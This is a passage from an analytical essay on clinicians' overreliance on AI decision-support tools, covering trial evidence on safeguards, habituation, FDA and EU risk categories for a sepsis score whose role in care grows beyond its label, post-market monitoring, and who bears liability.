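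Physicians also took somewhat longer when they answered first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not fully follow the instructions, and some gave the AI the case without their own answer. Without those six, the average was 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than when the AI went first, and that difference was statistically significant.

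Everett and colleagues found that when physicians gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's analysis, the analysis improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36 percent of cases and lowered them in 8 percent. Forming an opinion first therefore didn't fully protect physicians from being misled. The researchers planted no errors, so they did not measure overreliance directly.

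*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) did include dangerous advice. In the simulated ward described above, 38 physicians chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, then saw the supposed AI's recommendation. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 percent of the safe ones.

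Every physician chose a dose first, so the study can't show how much that helped. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and so easier to recognize. Outside the experiment, unsafe recommendations should be rarer, so rejecting safe ones could become a bigger problem. If software gave 1,000 recommendations and 10 were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would reject about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. Rejecting the safe ones may do little harm if the physicians' own doses are just as good, but if the software's doses are better, much of their benefit would be lost.

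### Training and warnings

Training is supposed to teach clinicians how AI fails so that they look for errors. The first trial in Pakistan showed that a 20-hour course is not enough. The nudge trial required at least 10 hours of training, and its physicians still benefited from a further safeguard. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the effect of training is unknown, including whether it makes physicians more likely to reject good advice.

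Researchers would have to assign training at random and then test physicians on both right and wrong advice to measure its effect. That effect probably depends on what the training teaches. A course in general suspicion could make clinicians reject right and wrong advice alike more often, whereas practice with a particular product's mistakes might teach them when to doubt it. Experience alone may not be enough, since the doctors in the online experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome and still treated patients according to meaningless labels.

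Warnings take almost no time, which makes them attractive to regulators. But no trial appears to have tested whether a warning like the one on every US sepsis label changes clinicians' decisions. The accuracy notice in the nudge trial is similar to a warning, but every physician who saw it also saw the traffic light, so the trial couldn't isolate the notice's effect. Everett and colleagues told their participants that the AI's output could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it, yet the output made some answers worse.

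A warning that is the same for every patient doesn't help a clinician identify which output is wrong. If it has any effect, it will probably make clinicians more doubtful of right and wrong advice alike. It also works only if they read it. In a 2022 letter about stroke software, the FDA suggested that some providers did not know what the software was for, although the labeling included that information.

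### Why a safeguard may fade

Most trials of safeguards last an hour or two, but clinicians may use a product for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behavior changes with repeated use.

They divide the total effect of advice into two parts. The immediate effect, δ, is the change in outcomes when someone receives advice for the first time. The habituation effect, Δ, is the further change that comes from having received it many times before. The total effect, τ, is their sum:

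τ = δ + Δ

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard. Suppose a traffic light improves physicians' scores by 8 points on the first day, but the benefit shrinks by 6 points over a year of use, leaving 2. A trial with six cases mostly measures the first-day effect, δ, so it would show a benefit close to 8 points.

Safeguards could fade because checking rarely finds an error in practice. The nudge trial planted errors in half of the cases. If a careful check takes one minute and catches every error, a physician in that trial would find an error every two minutes on average. With software that is wrong once in a hundred cases, finding one would take 100 minutes. A physician who stops checking after weeks without an error is making an understandable choice, but will miss the next error.

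Clinicians can also learn to satisfy a safeguard without thinking. In the veterinary study, the form began with every finding set to "no". A hurried radiologist could submit it unchanged, see the AI's answer and then copy it. The record would look like careful work, with a first opinion followed by a revision. The physicians who skipped steps in the GPT-4 trial did so within an hour, even with a researcher running the session.

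Safeguards could also become more effective with repeated use, if clinicians learn which signals to trust. Requiring clinicians to give their own opinion first might even slow their loss of skill, because they would keep practicing the decision. Nobody has yet followed these safeguards for long enough to know whether either happens.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could separate habituation to AI advice from changes in clinicians' skills. Some clinicians would always have the advice, some would never have it, and others would start or stop receiving it at different times. Comparing experienced users with new users on the same date would show habituation. Comparing clinicians who had just lost the advice with those who never had it would show whether their skills had changed. Researchers could study a safeguard the same way, by varying when clinicians have it.

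### Opportunity to review and actual review

These results are a problem for rules that only require that clinicians be able to review advice, such as the fourth US criterion for decision support and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A product can meet both even if clinicians almost never catch its mistakes.

Regulators still have good reason to require that software show the basis for its recommendations. Clinicians can't check a recommendation without seeing its basis, and disclosure also helps outside experts find faults. Regulators can inspect a screen or a manual before a product goes on sale, when no one knows how hospitals will use it. But they shouldn't assume that clinicians will notice a visible fault. In the Michigan study, heatmaps gave clinicians what they needed to question the biased models, and accuracy still fell by 9 points.

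A better test would have clinicians use the finished product on cases where its advice is right and cases where it is wrong. The maker would report how often clinicians followed each kind of advice, with and without the safeguard. Both figures are needed because a maker that reported only how often clinicians rejected wrong advice could improve its result by making them distrust all advice from the product. The FDA already says that makers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion, so it could recommend this test without a new law. The test would add cost, and it would have to be repeated in hospitals to detect whether the safeguard's effect fades.

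Rules about review also tend to assume that clinicians will examine the software's reasoning if they have time. The physicians in the intensive care simulation had no time limit, yet they looked no more at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They still rejected most of the unsafe advice, perhaps because it differed so much from the dose they had already chosen. Neither the US criterion nor Article 14 requires clinicians to make their own decision before seeing the software's advice.

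## Should the risk category follow actual use?

Rules that give clinicians a chance to review advice can't ensure that they do so. Regulators could respond by basing a product's risk category on the part its output actually plays in care, instead of the part its maker assigns to it. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, a 2023 article in JAMA, Rohan Khera, Melissa Simon and Joseph Ross warned that software meant only to assist clinicians can harm patients when clinicians defer to it. Their concern leads to an argument for use-based classification:

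1. Risk categories exist to match regulatory scrutiny to possible harm.
2. The harm an output can do depends on its role in use.
3. The role in use can differ from the labeled role.
4. Therefore, a category based only on the label can set scrutiny too low.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is mostly right, since N12's categories rank software by its impact on patients. But before a company spends money on a product, it also uses the categories to see what evidence it will need, and regulators use them to help decide where to send a limited number of reviewers. A category that changed whenever a hospital rewrote a protocol would not work well for either purpose.

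For the second premise, suppose software gives a wrong output for a share *e* of patients, a wrong output spoils the clinician's decision with probability *r*, and each spoiled decision causes an average harm of *h*. The expected harm per patient is *e* × *r* × *h*. The label affects this figure only if it changes what clinicians do. If the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, it spoils 5 decisions at a hospital where *r* is 5 percent and 50 at a hospital where *r* is 50 percent.

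The formula leaves out the benefit of correct outputs, which also grows with the software's role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an August JAMA opinion piece by former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and others, who argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. If they are right, giving the software a larger role could reduce total harm.

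That would not remove the need for scrutiny, however. When clinicians defer to software, the patient's outcome depends more on whether the software is right, so evidence of its accuracy should matter more, including to a hospital that wants the software to make decisions.

There is good evidence that an output's actual role can differ from its labeled role, but little evidence of how often it does. The FDA warned about stroke software in 2022 without estimating how many hospitals misused it, and the accounts of sepsis protocols come from a few nurses. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that labels can lead to too little scrutiny. They can also lead to too much, as when everyone ignores an alert labeled "drive".

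This conclusion also doesn't establish that the category should follow use. A regulator could accept it and instead ask hospitals to justify what they do with the output. A new category might not change much. Under the EU's guidance, for example, a notified body assesses sepsis software whether it informs or drives clinical decisions. Patients need evidence that the software is good enough for the role it has, and a higher category is useful only if it produces that evidence.

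### Five options for one sepsis score

Suppose a company sells a sepsis score labeled "inform" to three hospitals. The first displays the score for doctors to weigh. At the second, nurses draw blood whenever the score is high. At the third, nurses start antibiotics under a standing order when the score is high. Sepsis is a critical condition, so N12 puts the "inform" role in category II. Drawing blood would fit category III. Starting antibiotics on the score alone would fit category IV, because it treats the score much like a diagnosis.

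| Option | What happens to the score |
|---|---|
| Keep the labeled role and enforce it | Stays in II if "inform" is an honest description |
| Classify by reasonably foreseeable use | Starts in III, because a high score predictably leads to tests |
| Set a provisional category | Starts in II and moves up if monitoring shows a larger role |
| Go by severity alone | Shares one category with all other software for critical conditions |
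| Place duties on hospitals | Stays in II, but the hospitals that attach actions must justify them |

AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, comes closest to supporting enforcement of the "inform" label. The group told the FDA, according to Healthcare Dive, that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and monitoring devices after sale, and that duplicative requirements could undermine safety and innovation. The American Hospital Association also wants to preserve the line Congress drew between software that supports clinicians' decisions and software that replaces them.

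N12 lists risk prediction under "drive", so a regulator who enforced the definitions strictly would move the sepsis score to category III before any hospital installed it. That would cover the hospital that draws blood. But enforcing the label against the maker would not address the antibiotics, because the maker never suggested them.

**Foreseeable use.** This option best fits the concern that Khera, Simon and Ross raised, although the FDA has recently moved closer to such a scheme. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), reads the agency's discussion paper on generative AI as a signal that it will characterize devices by substance and context, in a way that is "not label-driven". The firm advises companies to reexamine any product whose output "could foreseeably direct a patient or clinician toward a specific clinical action."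 However, the discussion paper proposes no policy and treats some risk scores as non-directive.

For the sepsis score, a regulator would ask what hospitals are likely to do with a high result, given the disease, the alert's design and experience with similar products. Hospitals have linked tests to sepsis alerts for years, so category III would be easy to justify. Category IV would be harder to justify unless standing orders for antibiotics were common.

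Making the risk category follow actual use is a smaller change than it sounds, because a maker that labels an output "inform" is already predicting how clinicians will use it. Regulators would only have to stop accepting that prediction when experience contradicts it. In the US, though, Congress would probably have to act, because the law ties the intended use in a 510(k) review to the proposed labeling.

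A test based on foreseeable use could cover too much. Some clinicians will defer to almost any output, so a regulator who counted every possible instance would leave no products in the "inform" category. The regulator would have to consider what an ordinary hospital is likely to do, and a display of recent laboratory results could then stay at the lowest level.

Under a provisional category, the maker would start with the category its label supports, collect data on use, and accept a new category if the data showed that the software played a larger role than the label describes. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale if monitoring afterward were stronger. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues,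 2026) proposes evidence in stages, with a trial in real clinical workflows around the time of clearance and a larger trial of patient outcomes later. Neither idea would change a category because the software's role had grown, but both allow for questions that can't be answered until people use the product.

A provisional risk category should probably only move up. If it also moved down when clinicians ignored the output, an alert so poor that everyone dismissed it would be regulated more lightly. A hospital that later took the alert seriously would then be using a product that few people had checked.

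It's uncertain whether the FDA could run such a scheme. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that the approach in the discussion paper would "almost certainly" require changes to the statute. Lenz adds that the FDA's device center has in practice been reluctant to accept evidence gathered after sale in place of evidence gathered before it. The PATIENT AI Act, the Senate discussion draft, would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. That would speed up reviews of new code, but an output's role can change without any change to the code.

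Regulators could base the risk category only on the severity of the patient's condition, without distinguishing between informing and driving a decision. The wording of the EU's Rule 11 comes close, since its higher classes depend on how much harm a decision could do. Makers would then gain nothing by understating an output's role, and a shift from informing to driving decisions would no longer make the category wrong.

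But the regulator would have to choose one category for everything in N12's critical row. If it chose IV, a program that gathers a septic patient's test results on one screen would face the same scrutiny as one that diagnoses sepsis, and makers of simple, useful displays might give up. If it chose II, diagnostic software would get too little scrutiny. Using severity alone solves the problem of misleading labels, but only by ignoring differences between programs that affect patients.

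**Duties on hospitals.** A hospital that sets a rule tying an action to a score could be required to record the reason, check the evidence and name someone who can suspend the rule. The EU's AI Act will place some duties of this kind on hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health systems create AI "formularies", which are lists of tools they have vetted against local standards and whose performance they track.

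This is the only option that covers a hospital that gives antibiotics based on the score without also burdening one that only displays it. It's also the only one that puts the duty on the party that wrote the protocol. Its weakness is that some facilities, especially rural ones, may lack the staff or money for AI governance and monitoring, as the hospital association told the FDA.

The options can be combined. Foreseeable use is the best starting point for the product's category because it can be assessed with existing data. Hospital duties can then cover unusual protocols that no maker would have predicted.

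### Objections to following use

Regulators can't observe how hospitals use a product before it is sold, so a scheme that relies only on observed use can't work. One that relies on foreseeable use still could. Before launch, makers can test how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice, and regulators can look at what happened with earlier products of the same type. Predictions based on this evidence may be wrong, but the maker's own prediction of how the product will be used may be wrong too.

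Makers don't control hospitals, so a careful company could see its product reclassified because a customer wrote a reckless protocol. That would be unfair if a single hospital could cause it. But if half of the customers use the score to start treatment, the maker's evidence no longer covers the ordinary use of its product, whoever is to blame. Makers also have some control over how their products are used, since they decide whether an alert interrupts the nurse, which threshold is the default and whether the output can connect to an order.

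If the category followed actual use, the same sepsis score could be in category II in one town and category IV in the next, which would be unworkable. Regulators could instead authorize each role separately. The maker could first get permission to display the score, then to use it for nurse-led testing, with evidence for each. The IMDRF's 2025 supplement supports this approach, because it treats identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. The same accuracy data could serve for every role, so the extra work would mostly concern what happens after the score appears.

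Separate authorizations could also build on the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA already allows. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future modifications and can then make some of them without a new submission. A similar plan for roles could specify in advance what evidence would justify the step from display to testing.

*Makers may avoid looking for role drift.* Finding it could move their product into a higher risk category. This is the most serious problem for a provisional category, and asking makers to be honest won't solve it. The regulator would have to require a study of actual use when it authorizes the product, set a deadline, and treat missing data as a reason for a higher category. It could also let a company that reports drift promptly keep selling the product while gathering evidence. Hospitals have a similar reason not to look, since a record of clinicians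 following wrong advice could hurt them in a lawsuit.

*Stricter rules may keep helpful tools from patients.* The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA in October that a badly calibrated framework for generative AI could delay patients' access to beneficial tools, discourage investment or cause the US to lose its lead in medical AI. The San Diego sepsis study estimated about 22 fewer deaths in five months at two emergency departments. If that estimate is right and the benefit continued at the same rate, delaying the alert by a year would mean about 50 more deaths at those two departments.

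But the estimate doesn't show what the same alert would do if it triggered fluids automatically. The Chamber itself says, fairly, that a framework can be poorly calibrated "in either direction". A higher category should require evidence about the larger role by a deadline, but need not take the product away from hospitals that use it in a more limited role.

### Could regulators see role drift?

All of this assumes someone would notice the change in use. The FDA learns about device problems largely through reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The reporting rules cover user error, so a death that followed misplaced trust in a score could in principle be reportable.

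This reporting system is poorly suited to detecting role drift. A false sepsis flag isn't a malfunction if the maker disclosed that most flags are false. If a nurse draws blood because of the flag and the test is negative, the patient has lost some blood and money, but there is no injury to report. If the software misses a patient who then dies, the record may contain no alert to connect with the death. The reports also don't include the number of patients for whom clinicians followed the software, so even an accurate count of injuries would not give an injury rate.

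Andrea Downing, who heads the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote to the FDA that patients experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about why their care changed, and that traditional reporting measures rarely include these burdens. The hospital association asked the agency to add AI-specific risks to its measures of adverse events. It would also help to ask whether a software output preceded the decision and what the hospital's protocol required staff to do with that output.

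Recalls are no better as a signal that a score's role has grown. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in which 6 percent were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. But a company recalls a product because something is wrong with it, and a score whose role has grown may work exactly as designed.

The FDA sought comments on the real-world performance of AI devices in its *Request For Public Comment* of September 30, 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists human-AI interaction and triggers for reassessment among the topics, so commenters could have raised role drift. But Newberger (2025) explains in *Request for Comments* that the agency was asking about ways to manage performance drift, such as detecting changes in input and output. Those methods can miss role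 drift, because a score's inputs, outputs and accuracy can stay the same after installation while its role in care grows.

Of the more than 100 comments submitted, most of those Healthcare Dive describes didn't address this possibility. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after sale, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring. That is reasonable for performance, although even a locked model can become less accurate as patients change. It's wrong for role drift, because what changes is how the hospital uses the model. The hospital association wanted the FDA to concentrate on software for diagnosis and treatment and to leave out clinical decision support. This would exempt the tools labeled for the smallest role, which have the most room to drift.

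Dan Noyes, a patient with a chronic illness who works on health care AI, came closest to asking whether the risk category should follow actual use. He wanted patients to be told how AI tools are involved in decisions about their care. To tell them truthfully, a hospital would have to find out how its clinicians actually use the tools.

A maker could easily collect some of the information by asking each customer once a year what its alert threshold is, who receives the alert and what action its protocol requires. The answers would reveal the standing order for antibiotics, but not a ward where doctors have stopped questioning the score. Finding that would require withholding the output from a random sample of cases, as the Swedish ambulance centers did. A regulator might need to do this at only a few hospitals per product, provided the maker didn't choose them.

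According to Crowell & Moring, the generative AI paper also includes a method in which makers would periodically retest their product against thresholds set in advance. This would catch a model that had become less accurate, but it tests the product without the clinicians who use it.

### What few outcome trials can show

Trials in working hospitals would avoid much of this difficulty because they measure what happens to patients when staff use the software, including any effects of overreliance. Such trials are rare. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025.

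| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Those outcomes include death, serious illness, readmission and quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for these outcomes, and companies sponsored 32. Three-quarters of the trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only 3 had a linked trial.

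The figure of 3 is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they couldn't open in full, and did not systematically look for unregistered studies, so they could easily have missed a hospital's own trial of a cleared product. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have less outcome evidence than others. But even if the true count were 40 times higher, fewer than a tenth of the devices would have outcome evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023, gives a similar picture. Study details were available for 368 of them, and only 6 of those studies were randomized trials.

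Neither figure measures role drift. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record how autonomous each device was or how closely physicians oversaw it, so they can't compare "inform" with "drive". Their best-known example of failure, Epic's first sepsis model, was not an FDA-cleared device and is not included in their count. Software that doesn't go through device review may well have even less evidence behind it, but we can't conclude that from this study.

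Their remedy begins with tests on diverse past data before clearance, followed by a prospective study of at least 500 patients in real workflows. After clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers would measure outcomes. The second stage would be the most useful for detecting role drift, since it includes usability and safety in ordinary work. The final trial may be too small to detect a change in outcomes. A simple randomized trial would need about 8,100 patients with sepsis to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 11.4 to 9.5 percent, the effect estimated in San Diego. Hospitals could also change how they use the product soon after the trial ends, and a good result would hold only for the role that the trial tested.

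### Who should be responsible?

In October 2026, the comments on the FDA's generative AI paper turned into a dispute over who should do this work. The FDA had asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups were lobbying the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

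Hospitals had made a similar case before. In Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*, the hospital association points out that developers may treat parts of an algorithm as proprietary, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws in a model or notice when its performance drifts. The American College of Surgeons likewise told the FDA in 2025 that vendors should be responsible for monitoring, not surgeons or other clinicians.

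This argument is strong for accuracy but weak for role drift. A small hospital can't be expected to discover why a model does badly on patients with leukemia, while the maker can pool data from hundreds of customers. But a hospital doesn't need the source code to know that its own protocol calls for nurses to start fluids, and the maker may never see that protocol.

An American Medical Association (AMA) principle could settle both cases. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panelist states the AMA's position that liability should fall on whoever is "best situated to manage the risks of poor AI performance". If this principle were applied consistently, the developer would be liable for a faulty score and for a design that invites careless acceptance, and the hospital would be liable for a rule that turns the score into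 an order. A doctor would be liable for a decision only if the hospital had left the doctor the time and authority to make it.

The AMA's newer policy covers only part of this. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on November 9, 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. When a defective product harms a patient, the policy would place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the physician. In June, the AMA had also adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The two positions are largely compatible, since a physician can supervise a tool and still have no way of detecting a hidden defect. But a score that works as described,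 in a role that its maker never proposed, isn't obviously defective, and the policy as reported doesn't specify who would be liable in that case.

Protection for refusing advice is the more promising half because it would reduce the fear of blame that leads clinicians to act on alerts they think are false. It would help more if it covered nurses, who are often the ones expected to follow the protocol.

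One US rule already places duties on hospitals according to the tools they use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalized the rule, section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2024 to implement the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health care. It applies to health providers that receive federal funds, which include nearly all hospitals, and covers their use of "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools are medical devices. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

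The maker's label does not exempt a provider from the rule. When HHS proposed the rule, it wrote that a provider is still responsible for avoiding discriminatory actions even if it did not design the algorithm or doesn't know how it works, according to an article hosted by AAPM, an association of medical physicists. The rule also binds hospitals, and it requires only reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, therefore overstated clinicians' liability in May 2024 when he complained, as quoted by Law360, that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now" if an algorithm leads to discrimination.

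Those two duties took effect on May 1, 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi set aside the wider rule to the extent it covered gender identity, but the duties concerning decision tools otherwise remained in force at the end of 2025. It is less clear whether they have changed since. A hospital would have to examine the sepsis score if the score uses the patient's age, as many do. But the rule concerns only discrimination, so section 92.210 would not prohibit a standing order that gave unnecessary antibiotics to patients of every age, sex and race at the same rate.
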